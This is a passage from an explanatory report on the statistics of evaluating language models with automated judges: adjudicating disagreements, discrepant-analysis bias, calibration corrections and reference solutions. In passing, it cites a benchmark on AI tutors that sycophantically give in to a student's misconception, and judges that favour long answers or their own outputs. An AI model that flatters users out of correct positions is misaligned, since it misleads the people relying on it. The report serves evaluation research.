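Some of the judges' faults were visible without any correct labels. Thirty-five responses from one candidate coach ran on until they hit the length limit, mostly with repeated or unrelated text. Granite-4.2-30B, a local judge, gave these responses almost the same average correctness score as the intact ones (0.936 and 0.935 out of 1). GPT-6.1 Sol rated them slightly more complete than the intact ones.

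In the third stage, DeShong and colleagues measured how well the two commercial judges' scores correlated with each other, and kept a local judge on a given quality if its correlation with them was not clearly lower. Two local judges, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, passed on six of the seven qualities. The standard was sometimes low. For example, the commercial judges' scores for safety correlated at only 0.34. A judge could also pass because the data were too noisy to show a difference, as Gemma did on relevance, where its correlation was 0.16 below that between the commercial judges.

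GPT-6.1 Sol raised 39 hallucination flags that none of the other four judges raised. It may have been oversensitive, or it may have been the only judge to detect invented claims. DeShong and colleagues say they cannot tell which without experts, and plan to include these flags in the expert review. A latent class model would have treated the flags as errors because the other four judges disagreed, which would be wrong if GPT-6.1 Sol can detect inventions that they miss.

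### Looking again at the disagreements

In adjudication, people examine such cases directly. Li, Miao and colleagues used it to compare JEV with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 990 items from public benchmarks. In a blinded review, reviewers re-examined every item on which either judge disputed the benchmark's label. Of the 69 disputed items from JudgeBench, a benchmark of objectively checkable questions, they sided with GPT-6 on 57 and with JEV on one. This is strong evidence that GPT-6 is the better judge of such questions, but it doesn't show how often both judges are wrong.

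Rechecking a model's apparent failures can also reveal errors in the reference solutions. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems, along with their solutions, from specialists. A typical problem would take a world expert up to about a day. GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to fail several of them, so the researchers consulted the specialists, who found subtle errors in their own solutions. After the corrections, Astra's answers to these problems were all correct, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

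If the specialists had not rechecked their reference answers where the model disagreed, the benchmark would have recorded the model's better answers as failures. The specialists were highly competent and had written the problems themselves, so even an excellent reference can contain errors that only show up through such disagreements. They could recognise the errors once they knew where to look, which is easier than avoiding them.

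Some apparent errors came from underspecified problems. After the final runs, Chandra and colleagues found two problems that did not state every convention needed to solve them. They changed the answer key to accept the conventions the tested models had chosen, which is the right way to treat an underspecified problem.

Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, applied adjudication to published datasets. They took 160 items from each of four datasets in which people had marked whether a text was factually consistent with a source. An ensemble of four language models, each with four prompts, labelled the items again. Two of the researchers then examined the items on which the ensemble and the original label differed, without seeing either label, and discussed any on which they disagreed. The study's percentages correspond to these counts:

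| Dataset | Disagreements | Original label wrong | Ensemble wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM, summaries | 63 | 27 | 36 |
| BEGIN, dialogue | 55 | 34 | 21 |
| VitaminC, fact-checking | 28 | 13 | 15 |
| PAWS, paraphrases | 36 | 10 | 26 |

The original labels were wrong on 6% to 21% of the items, depending on the dataset. When the ensemble was more than 95% confident in a different label, the original was wrong over two thirds of the time. Overall, though, the reviewers sided with the original label slightly more often than with the ensemble's, and the ensemble was more accurate than the original labels only on BEGIN.

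Correcting the labels raised GPT-4's measured accuracy from 73% to 83% and moved it from third to first among nine models. DeBERTa-v3, a smaller model trained on the datasets' original labels, fell from second to eighth. It may have learned some of the labellers' mistakes, which counted as correct under the original labels.

However, Nahum and colleagues kept the original label wherever the ensemble agreed with it. When both were wrong, the error stayed in the corrected data, and models that made the same mistake still got credit for it. The labels therefore probably contain more errors than the study reports, and GPT-4, which was part of the ensemble, may be less than 83% accurate.

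### Why both accuracies come out too high

Suppose raters and a judge mark 1,000 answers as good or bad. The raters are right on 80%, the judge is right on 85%, and both are wrong on the same 100 answers.

| | Judge right | Judge wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Raters right | 750 | 50 |
| Raters wrong | 100 | 100 |

The judge and the raters disagree on 150 of 1,000 answers. An adjudicator who never makes a mistake reviews these 150 and finds the judge right on 100 and the raters right on 50. If the researchers assume that the verdicts on the other 850, where the two agree, are correct, they count 100 errors by the raters and 50 by the judge, so the raters appear to be 90% accurate and the judge 95%.

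The judge's lead of five points is correct, but both accuracies are ten points too high. The 100 shared errors are among the agreements, where nobody looked, so they drop out of both counts. In general,

measured accuracy = true accuracy + share of items that both get wrong

Subtracting one accuracy from the other cancels the shared errors, so a developer can use the disagreements alone to determine whether the judge is better than the raters. But counting only the disagreements would put the judge's error rate at 5%, when it is actually 15%.

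Because the bias grows with the overlap, it can also reverse the ranking of two judges. Judge A from the earlier example is right on 95% of the answers and makes 40 mistakes that the raters don't make. Judge B is right on 82% and makes 30 such mistakes. If researchers adjudicate each judge's disagreements with the raters, A appears 96% accurate and B 97%.

The same raters, who are right on 80% of the answers, appear to be 81% accurate in the study of judge A and 95% accurate in the study of judge B. Each judge's lead over the raters is still correct, at 15 points for A and 2 points for B, so researchers should compare the judges by these leads. They could also adjudicate the answers on which A and B disagree.

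The size of the bias depends on how easily two labellers can reach the same wrong verdict. If the only verdicts are "good" and "bad", any two labellers who are both wrong will agree. The problems in *TheoPhysEval* have numerical answers that are hard to guess, so a model will rarely match a wrong solution unless it has made the same mistake. The bias in the scores is therefore probably small, though not necessarily zero, even though Chandra and colleagues describe rechecking only apparent failures. On one four-dimensional problem, both Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 used formulas from a published paper that hold only in five dimensions. A specialist who adapted the paper's calculation carelessly could have made the same mistake.

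### The same problem in medicine

Medical researchers call this procedure discrepant analysis. As the systematic review *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* describes it, they compare a new test with an imperfect reference test, and patients with conflicting results take a third test that decides between them. The review says that experts typically advise against the procedure because its estimates are biased.

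The debate began with DNA tests for chlamydia, which could detect infections that the older culture test missed. Hadgu (1996), in *The discrepancy in discrepant analysis*, pointed out that the accuracy estimates for these tests were too high, and would stay too high even if a perfect test resolved the conflicts. The example above has the same problem, since even a perfect adjudicator would see only 150 of the 1,000 answers. Others replied that the bias was small for specificity, the share of uninfected people who test negative. Hadgu (2001), in *Discrepant analysis*, disputed this and called the method "unscientific".

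*Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* found that the bias is usually positive. Its size depends on the accuracy of all three tests and on the proportion of abnormal specimens. The FDA, which regulates diagnostic tests in the United States, works through an example of the procedure in an appendix to its statistical guidance.

Researchers still use the procedure. *A retrospective evaluation of the Euroarray STI-11 multiplex system* compared a new test for sexually transmitted infections with earlier results on 313 specimens. The results conflicted on 53, and the researchers retested 52 of these with a third test. It agreed with the new test on 34 and with the earlier result on 18, which suggests that the new test was more accurate on the disputed specimens. But the researchers did not use the third test on the 260 specimens where the results agreed. The third test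 also used the same DNA preparations, so if a preparation had failed to capture a bacterium's DNA, the retest could not have detected it either.

Adjudicators of AI outputs can likewise share mistakes with the people they are checking. If an adjudicator settles only 90% of disputes correctly, whichever side is right, the judge's measured lead in the example shrinks from five points to four. An adjudicator with the same training as the raters may distort the result more, by siding with them whenever they make a mistake common in the field. Hiding which verdict came from the judge prevents open favouritism but does not stop the adjudicator from sharing the raters' mistakes.

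### Auditing the agreements

The remedy is for the adjudicator to examine a random sample of the items on which judge and raters agree, along with all the disagreements. In the example, 100 of the 850 agreements are wrong, so an audit of 100 agreements would find about 12 errors, which implies about 102 shared errors among all 850. Adding these to the errors already found gives 152 for the judge and 202 for the raters, or accuracies of 84.8% and 79.8%, both close to the true values. The adjudicator has examined 250 answers instead of 1,000.

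The estimate of 12% comes from a small sample, so the judge's accuracy has a 95% margin of error of about five points. A random sample of 250 answers, drawn without regard to agreement, would narrow this to about four points but would estimate the judge's lead over the raters much less precisely. The best way to divide the adjudicator's time therefore depends on whether the judge's accuracy or its lead over the raters matters more.

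Measuring how often judges disagree is no substitute for auditing the cases where they agree. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) reports disagreement between two automated judges, alongside human adjudication, as a sign of how reliable its labels are. Its benchmark tests whether AI tutors keep correcting a student's misconception when the student presses them to agree. The tutors' responses are hard to judge because politely correcting the student and politely giving in can look alike. If both judges mistake giving in for a correction, they agree on the wrong label, and the error doesn't show up in their disagreement rate.

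If an audit of 100 agreements finds no errors, up to about 3% of all agreements could still be wrong. In the example, that would be about 25 of the 850 agreements, half as many as the judge's 50 known errors.

Researchers should also mix the agreements with the disagreements and hide all earlier verdicts, because adjudicators who know that everyone agreed on an item have little reason to look closely. Even then, adjudicators get no help locating a suspicious step, whereas the physicists got that help from Astra's answers. Finding an error that both the judge and the raters missed takes more skill than settling a dispute between them. An adjudicator who overlooks the same flaws as the raters would pass most of the 100 shared errors, and the audit would appear to confirm that the judge is right on 95% of the answers.

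## Correcting a judge with a few expert labels

Suppose experts can label a model's answers correctly but have time for only a few hundred. Those answers form a calibration set, which researchers use to measure and correct a judge's errors. The judge then marks thousands of answers that no expert has seen. The usual aim is to estimate the model's score, the share of its answers that are good, more precisely than the expert labels alone would allow.

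### Two corrections

Suppose experts and a judge both mark 200 randomly chosen answers from one model.

| | Judge: pass | Judge: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts: good | 108 | 12 | 120 |
| Experts: bad | 24 | 56 | 80 |
| Total | 132 | 68 | 200 |

The judge alone then marks another 10,000 answers and passes 69% of them. That figure is probably too high, because the judge passed 66% of the answers in the calibration set, although only 60% of those answers were good.

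The older correction is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It uses the judge's sensitivity *q*₁, the share of good answers that it passes (108/120 = 0.90), and its specificity *q*₀, the share of bad answers that it fails (56/80 = 0.70). If a share *θ* of the answers is good, the judge passes

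*p* = *θq*₁ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *q*₀)

Solving for *θ* gives the estimate:

*θ* = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1)/(*q*₁ + *q*₀ − 1) = (0.69 + 0.70 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.65

The denominator is called Youden's *J*. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes good and bad answers at the same rate.

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, does not need the two error rates. It measures by how much the judge overrates or underrates the calibration set on average, and subtracts that bias from the judge's figure for the large set:

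*θ* = 0.69 − (0.66 − 0.60) = 0.63

A refinement called PPI++ starts from the experts' own figure and adds only part of the difference between the judge's pass rates on the two sets:

*θ* = 0.60 + *λ*(0.69 − 0.66)

The weight *λ* is chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible, which gives about 0.63 here. The other two corrections fit the same formula, with *λ* = 1 for PPI and *λ* = 1/*J* = 1.67 for Rogan–Gladen.

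| Method | *λ* | Estimate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert labels alone | 0 | 60% | ±6.8 points |
| PPI++ | 0.63 | 62% | ±5.4 points |
| PPI | 1 | 63% | ±5.9 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.67 | 65% | ±8.7 points |

In this example, the Rogan–Gladen estimate is less precise than an estimate from the expert labels alone. The three-point gap between the two pass rates could easily be chance, and Rogan–Gladen magnifies it. The method also does not use the fact that 60% of a random sample was good. This is a drawback here, but it means that Rogan–Gladen still works when the calibration set is not a random sample, for example because researchers added extra bad answers, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both sets. Plain PPI does not work in that case.

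The margins come from formulas in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, a systematic comparison by Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026). They prove that, for pass-or-fail verdicts and large random samples, PPI is more precise than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect. Under the same conditions, PPI++ with the best *λ* is as precise as any method can be, and so is a maximum likelihood fit of the score and the two error rates. In simulations with a judge that was right 60% of the time, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals.

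Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena. They compared Claude Opus 4 with three other models, using 414 to 494 votes per pair, and treated a random tenth of the votes as the calibration set. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 served as judges. Over 1,000 random splits, the 90% intervals for Claude's win rate were on average 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++, 35 to 44 with PPI, and 76 to 96 with Rogan–Gladen, which barely narrows down the win rate. Without correction, the judges' intervals never contained the true rate in three of the six combinations of judge and model pair.

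### Using one calibration set for several models

Rogan–Gladen remains attractive because it may need fewer expert labels than PPI. If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for every model, researchers can measure them once and reuse them, while PPI needs new labels for each model.

But a judge's error rates can change with the model. Suppose a new model is also right 60% of the time, but its mistakes are more convincing, so the judge's specificity drops from 0.70 to 0.50. The judge passes 74% of the answers, which is 14 points too high. Correcting this with the old error rates gives 73%, which is still 13 points too high.

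*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that reuse can make a comparison much worse than leaving it uncorrected. Fiedler had two judges mark MMLU-Pro answers from two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The table gives Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points.

| Subject and judge | True lead | Raw judge | Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration | PPI++, separate calibration |
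|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | +13.7 |

Every raw and shared-calibration estimate favoured Qwen, with a 95% interval that excluded a tie. In biology, the judges barely distinguished Gemma's good answers from its bad ones (*J* was 0.09 and 0.18) but did better on Qwen's (0.38 and 0.53). Dividing by a small *J* magnifies any such mismatch. PPI++ got the direction right in biology but greatly overstated the lead.

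Fiedler recommends reporting *J* for each model and the difference between them, and weakening the conclusion if *J* is low or differs between models. Passing this check is not enough. In the mathematics results, the difference in *J* was compatible with zero, but the shared correction still produced a clear winner when the models were practically tied.

### Why a judge may only double the value of expert labels

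Dorner and colleagues prove that high agreement does not guarantee a small bias, so it does not justify skipping these corrections. If a judge's verdicts are correct on a share *r* of a model's answers, the model's measured score can be too high or too low by as much as 1 − *r*. With 90% agreement on 100 answers per model, the judge could pass ten bad answers from one model, making its score ten points too high, and fail ten good answers from another, making its score ten points too low. The order of two models is therefore certain only if their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − *r*), or 20 points in this example. Leading models often differ by only a few points, so ranking them with certainty would require agreement above 99% for each.

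Correction removes the bias, but it also limits what the judge can contribute. Let *ρ* be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the correct ones across a model's answers. Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can multiply the value of the expert labels by more than

1/(1 − *ρ*²)

however many answers the judge marks. The judge's verdicts account for a share *ρ*² of the variation in the correct verdicts, and only expert labels can supply information about the rest. The proof covers pass-or-fail verdicts and randomly chosen expert labels, and PPI++ reaches the limit when the judge marks an unlimited number of answers.

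| Correlation *ρ* | 100 expert labels are worth at most |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 133 |
| 0.70 | 196 |
| 0.90 | 526 |
| 0.95 | 1,026 |

In the example with 200 labels, *ρ*² is 0.385, so the labels are equivalent to at most about 325 labels. The judges that Chen and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena would help less. Based on the estimated error rates, the best combination of judge and model pair would be equivalent to about 28% more human votes, and the worst to about 2% more.

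The main theorem concerns judges of frontier models. If the judge's verdicts are correct at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model's answers, then *ρ*² is at most one half, so the judge can at most double the effective number of expert labels.

This condition is very restrictive. If 90% of a model's answers are good, a judge that passes every answer without reading it is right 90% of the time, and a judge that meets the theorem's condition is right no more often. The second judge can still be informative, depending on which mistakes it makes. At best, it fails all ten bad answers in every 100 and also fails ten good ones. Its *ρ*² is then 0.44, and 100 expert labels combined with its verdicts are as informative as 180 expert labels alone. The maximum equivalent number of labels approaches 200 as the model's score approaches 100%.

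For a model that is right 90% of the time, 100 expert labels alone give a 95% margin of error of about 5.9 points. Adding a judge that makes those labels as informative as 200 reduces the margin to 4.2 points, and a million more verdicts from the judge would not reduce it further. A one-point margin takes about 3,460 expert labels without a judge and at least 1,730 with such a judge.

The gain can also be much smaller. Dorner and colleagues show that for any agreement rate from 50% to just under 100%, a judge can be unbiased and still useless. For example, if a model is right 90% of the time and a judge marks a random tenth of its answers wrong, the judge's agreement rate is 82%. On average it reports the right score, but its verdicts do not correlate with the correct ones. Researchers can't know that the score is right without estimating it from expert labels, so the judge doesn't reduce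 the number of labels they need. If the evaluated model is right on every question that the judge gets right, which is the case in which agreement reverses rankings, 100 expert labels combined with the judge give at most the precision of 112 labels alone.

### Tests on models from 2024

Dorner and colleagues calculated the limit for real benchmarks. On MMLU, they again used the judge's own answers as the answer key. The limit was below two, often well below, except when the strongest models of the time judged LLaMA 2 7B, a far weaker model. It was below two even when GPT-4 judged the somewhat weaker Llama 3 70B.

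On MT-Bench, GPT-4 was the judge, and the majority vote of the human experts counted as the correct verdict. The limit was below two for all six models, though it came close for some.

Judges did better when they reported a probability instead of a pass or fail. With probabilities, Llama 3.1 405B slightly exceeded a factor of two when it judged Llama 3 70B, which was about five points less accurate than the judge, but not when it judged the stronger Claude 3.5.

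These results are weak evidence of how large the gain is with 2026 judges. The theorem still applies, because it concerns the judge relative to the model being judged, and both have improved.

### When judging is easier than answering

The theorem compares the judge's accuracy at marking answers with the model's accuracy at producing them. Dorner and colleagues assume that the two tasks are about equally hard, so that a weaker model will also meet the theorem's condition as a judge. This assumption holds for true-or-false questions, where the judge has to answer the question to mark a response. It is less clear for open-ended outputs, some of which are much easier to check than to produce. For example, a judge that can run code may catch errors in programs it could not have written.

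The theorem therefore applies to some open-ended tasks and not to others, and the way to find out is to measure the judge's accuracy on the calibration set. Dorner and colleagues name three exceptions themselves:

- **Easy checking:** The gain can exceed two if judging is much easier than the task, or if there is plenty of data to train a specialised judge. If the judge makes *ε* times as many mistakes as the model, with *ε* no greater than 1, the limit for PPI rises to 2/*ε*.
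- **Other ways of sampling:** Researchers can divide the questions into groups and estimate each group's score separately, because a judge that is weaker overall may be stronger in some groups. In practice this rarely helped. When Claude judged the slightly weaker GPT-4, the limit exceeded two in only 6 of MMLU's 57 subjects.
- **Weaker models:** Many applications use cheap models, and a strong judge can save many labels when evaluating those.

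The same judge becomes less useful as models improve. Suppose a judge is right on 95% of correct answers and 95% of incorrect ones. For a model that answers correctly 80% of the time, 100 expert labels plus this judge are worth about 370 expert labels without the judge. For a model that answers correctly 95% of the time, they are worth about 180.

Very hard tests have the same problem in reverse. If a model gets only 5% of the questions right, a judge that marks every answer wrong is correct 95% of the time, so a useful judge has to be more accurate than that.

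### Planning how many labels to collect

The same mathematics can tell researchers how many expert labels to collect. Kim treats an evaluation as two-stage sampling, in which the judge rates all *N* items and people rate a random subset of *n*. If a study without a judge would need *n*\* human ratings, the combined study is equally precise when

1/*n*\* = (1/*N*)[1 + (*N*/*n* − 1)(1 − *ρ*²)]

Suppose *n*\* is 200 and *ρ*² is 0.7. With 2,000 judge ratings, 65 human ratings are enough. More judge ratings would barely reduce that number, which cannot fall below *n*\*(1 − *ρ*²), or 60. Under the condition in the theorem by Dorner and colleagues, *ρ*² cannot exceed 0.5, so at least 100 human ratings would be needed.

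Kim also recommends collecting more human ratings for the kinds of items where the judge predicts those ratings poorly. In one example with two kinds of items, 500 of each, *ρ*² is 0.8 for one kind and 0.3 for the other. The design that needs the fewest human ratings uses 33 for the first kind and 61 for the second. But such designs saved at most about 13% of the human ratings compared with sampling everything at the same rate. A small pilot study can also overestimate *ρ*², which would lead the main study to collect too few ratings.

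Other designs adapt the procedure to particular kinds of evaluation. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) uses the judge's scores to choose which items people should check next, and its intervals stay valid no matter when the researchers stop checking. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) extends PPI to search engines, where people label single documents but the score is for a whole list of results.

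### Accepting a little bias

The limit of 1/(1 − *ρ*²) applies only to unbiased methods, so a method that tolerates some bias may do better. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates a model's failure rate and the judge's two error rates together by maximum likelihood. It restricts each error rate to a 75% credible interval, because an unrestricted fit can produce implausible error rates when there are few labels. If the calibration set contains only four failures and the judge caught three, the method keeps the judge's catch rate between roughly 44% and 87%. The intervals narrow as labels accumulate.

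On toxic comments and unsafe chatbot replies, this reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods, about as much as adding 10% more expert labels would. Grouping items by the judge's confidence raised the reduction to about 30% in the best case, with the largest gains when labels were scarce.

If the restriction is wrong and stays fixed, it leaves a bias that more data cannot remove. Shen and colleagues reduce this risk by deriving the ranges from the calibration set. But they then use the same labels both to set the ranges and to fit the model, which their theory does not cover.

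### Biases that comparisons cannot reveal

Some developers try to remove a known bias, such as a preference for long answers, without any trusted labels. They fit a statistical model to the judge's pairwise verdicts, in which the log-odds that answer *a* beats answer *b* are

*θ*ₐ − *θ*_b + *c*(*x*ₐ − *x*_b) + *κ*

Here *θ* is an answer's quality, *x* is 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one, *c* is the judge's bias toward long answers, and *κ* is its bias toward whichever answer comes first.

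*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that researchers cannot estimate *c*, the judge's preference for long answers, from its verdicts alone. Adding any amount to the quality of every long answer and subtracting the same amount from *c* leaves every predicted verdict unchanged. The data therefore fit equally well whether the long answers are better or the judge merely favors length. In 48 sets of real verdicts, the comparisons contained no information about *c*, and collecting 26 times as many did not help. Researchers can, however, measure the judge's preference for the first answer by swapping the order.

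A "debiased" ranking from such a model depends on an assumption, usually that length and quality are unrelated. On one group of pairs from LLMBar, a benchmark whose wrong choices are deliberately attractive, a correction for length and formatting raised a judge's agreement with the human labels from 58% to 86%, but the correction was fitted with the help of those labels. On SummEval, where people gave longer summaries higher scores, correcting for length without human labels made the judge worse at finding the best summaries.

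Xu, Zeng and colleagues offer two solutions. The first is to write the same content in a short and a long version, so that quality is equal by design and any preference between the two reveals *c*. The second is to collect a few trusted comparisons and apply the correction only if it doesn't reduce agreement with them. With at least ten trusted comparisons, this check accepted no harmful corrections in 6,000 trials, but even with 40 it accepted only 59% of helpful ones.

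### Ranking a model that no human has rated

New models appear faster than people can compare them. In *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimate where a new model would stand in a human ranking using only judges' verdicts on that model. They first use older models, which both people and judges have compared, to estimate how strongly each judge responds to differences that people care about and how text features sway it. They then apply these estimates to the judges' verdicts on the new model.

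They tested the method on 20 models from Chatbot Arena by treating each in turn as new. On average, the method's estimated rank for a model was 0.55 places from the human rank, compared with 0.85 for the next best method. The 95% intervals for the models' scores contained the human score for only 14 of the 20 models, although the human scores were also estimates.

Zhou and colleagues also prove that more judge verdicts cannot remove the uncertainty in the human scale. In a simulation with 1,000 human comparisons, increasing the judges' comparisons from 1,000 to 16,000 made the new model's score more precise but barely changed the part of the error due to the human sample. More judge verdicts keep helping only when the two models being compared are equally good.

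The method assumes that each judge has the same error rates on the new model as on the old ones. Fiedler's biology results show that a judge's error rates can differ greatly even between two existing models. The assumption is hardest to defend for a model that is better than all earlier ones, because it may make kinds of mistakes that neither the judges nor the voters have seen.

### When the expert labels are wrong

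All these corrections treat the expert labels as correct. If the experts make mistakes, the corrected score converges on the share of answers that the experts would pass.

Suppose 60% of a model's proofs are valid. The experts pass all the valid proofs and half of the invalid ones, so they pass 80% in total. A perfect judge passes only the valid 60%. Measured against the experts, this judge is 20 points too strict, so PPI raises its score to 80%. Rogan–Gladen gives the same result. The judge's sensitivity against the expert labels is 60/80 = 0.75 and its specificity is 1, so the estimate is 0.60/0.75 = 0.80. With 100 expert labels and unlimited verdicts from the judge, the 95% interval from PPI++ runs from about 74% to 86%. This interval excludes the true score of 60%, and more expert labels would only narrow it around 80%.

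In this example, the diagnostics *J* and *ρ*, like agreement, are higher for a judge that copies all of the experts' mistakes than for the perfect judge. The copy has a *J* and a *ρ* of 1, while the perfect judge has a *J* of 0.75.

Chew and Williams (2026) simulated this problem in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*. Two human coders labelled about a tenth of 50,000 items, and the goal was to estimate how strongly a property of the items was related to their correct label. A standard correction that treated the coders' majority vote as correct underestimated the relation by at least 41%, and its 95% intervals never contained the true value. The majority vote didn't help because both coders tended to err on the same difficult items. For the share of positive items, the coders' errors happened to nearly cancel out, leaving a bias of less than one point, but the intervals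 were still too narrow and contained the true share only 43% to 82% of the time. If experts mostly err by passing flawed proofs, their errors would not cancel out in this way.

Chew and Williams propose a second correction inside the first. An adjudicator reviews a random sample of the items the coders labelled. Disagreements are more likely to be selected, but every item has some chance. The adjudicator's verdicts correct the coders' labels, and the corrected labels then correct the automated ones. This method restored valid intervals and, when the coders' labels carried useful information, was more precise than using the adjudicated items alone.

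This requires correct labels from the adjudicator rather than from the coders. Chew and Williams define the target as the label the adjudication procedure would assign, and show that any bias in the adjudicator carries over to the result.

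## Giving graders reference solutions, critiques and debates

An expert who can't judge an output unaided may be able to judge it with a worked solution, a list of possible faults or a debate between two models. Automated judges can be given the same help. It makes grading easier, but the verdict then depends on the help. For example, a rater with a reference solution no longer has to solve the problem, but may fail a correct answer if the solution is wrong.

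### Showing the grader a solution

Privileged information is material that a grader receives and the model being graded does not. In *Graders Should Cheat*, Zhou, Arnold and colleagues (2025) proposed using it to let weak judges grade stronger models. It can be a worked solution, guidelines for one question, earlier ratings of other answers, search results or, for questions about a picture, a written description of the picture. The researchers add it to the judge's prompt.

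One study tested reference solutions on olympiad-level mathematics problems, of which GPT-4 Turbo could solve only about 10%. Human experts compared 136 pairs of solutions, and several automated judges compared the same pairs with and without a reference solution. The reference raised the correlation between Claude 3.5 Sonnet's verdicts and the experts' from 0.34 to 0.71. A program that checked only the final answers reached 0.60, so much of the benefit probably comes from having the right answer. Sonnet was also partly grading its own work, because it had written one of the two solutions in every pair.

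Two other results from the study are weaker evidence about accuracy. On RewardBench, a set of 2,985 answer pairs with human preferences, guidelines raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's agreement with the human labels from 88.1% to 94.4%. But for the chat and safety categories, Gemini had derived the guidelines from 20 rated answers in each subset, so the judge may have learned the labellers' habits from them. On Vibe-Eval, a set of questions about images, privileged information more than doubled the judges' correlation with the average of five raters. Zhou and colleagues describe having a model write guidelines from each question's human ratings, which would give the judge a summary of the labels it is supposed to match. However, the most useful privileged information on Vibe-Eval was a reference answer that experts had written separately.

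### Judges that cannot answer the question

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested whether a judge must be able to answer a question to grade other models' answers to it. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, spending about an hour on each. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three people marked each of the 1,200 answers as correct, incorrect or unsure. The researchers dropped the 14% of answers without a clear majority for correct or incorrect.

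Five of the six models then served as judges. In one test, they saw one correct and one incorrect answer and had to pick the correct one. The table shows kappa with the human labels for three of the judges, separately for questions the judge itself had answered correctly and those it had got wrong.

| Judge | Its own answer was | No reference | Own answer as reference | Human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
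| GPT-4o | right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | right | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | wrong | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | right | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | wrong | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

Without a reference, the judges agreed well with people only on questions the judges could answer themselves. Those questions may also be easier to grade for other reasons, but the human-written reference restored most of the agreement on the questions the judges had got wrong. With such references, the small Qwen model could grade better than GPT-4o did without them.

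A reference written by a model can also help. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the average kappa across the five judges was 0.46 without a reference, 0.61 with GPT-4o's answer and 0.69 with the human-written one. Krumdick and colleagues therefore recommend that people at least verify a model's reference answers if they don't write their own. Verifying them still requires someone who can recognise a correct answer.

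The annotators in this study, like the judge, had the human-written reference answers when they marked the models' work, so their labels are not independent of the references. A wrong reference could mislead the annotators and the judge in the same way, and their agreement would stay high. This was probably rare, because the professionals checked their references repeatedly, but it would not be visible in the kappas.

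Privileged information reduces some biases more than others. Zhou and colleagues found that a preference for longer answers could explain 73% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's errors on Vibe-Eval without privileged information and 64% with it. The share that a preference for its own answers could explain barely changed (43% without and 45% with). Krumdick and colleagues, by contrast, found that human-written references narrowed the gap between how judges treated their own answers and other models' answers. Both findings can be right, because a reference that halved every kind of error would leave each kind's share unchanged.

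### Wrong references and unexpected routes

Reference answers can contain errors. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 reference answers GPT-4 wrote for MT-Bench either were wrong or reached the right answer by invalid reasoning.

They also altered correct references to contain a mistake that changed the final answer. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, this reduced the average kappa to 0.21. A reference for a different question gave 0.50, slightly more than no reference. The judges could apparently ignore an irrelevant reference, but a plausible wrong one led them to fail correct answers. Occasionally a judge noticed the mistake, overruled the reference and graded the answer correctly. In most other cases where a judge passed an answer that contradicted the reference, it had made a reasoning error, such as claiming that the two agreed.

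Wrong references do the most damage when the graded model is better than whoever wrote them. A judge that follows them can then rank the better of two models below the worse one, as Dorner and colleagues showed for weak labellers. Rechecking the references wherever a strong model contradicts them, as the physicists did for *TheoPhysEval*, can reveal mistakes, but not those the model also makes.

Even a correct reference can mislead a judge if the output uses a different valid method. Suppose a reference proves that there are infinitely many primes by multiplying known primes and adding one, while a model shows that no two numbers in a certain infinite sequence share a prime factor, so each must contribute a new prime. Both proofs are valid but share almost no steps. Zhou and colleagues describe the judge's task as finding the response closest to the reference, which works for a numerical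 answer but would penalise the model's proof.

Developers can tell the judge to accept other approaches, or replace the worked solution with a list of what any valid proof must establish. The judge then has to check unfamiliar steps itself, so its verdict again depends on its own ability. Many open-ended outputs have this problem. For example, a research report can reach a sound conclusion from evidence that the reference's author never considered.

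### Critiques

A critique lists faults in a particular output, so nobody has to write a reference solution in advance. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), a language model wrote critiques of short summaries, and raters could use up to eight of them. With the critiques, raters found faults in 78% of the model's own summaries, compared with 54% without them.

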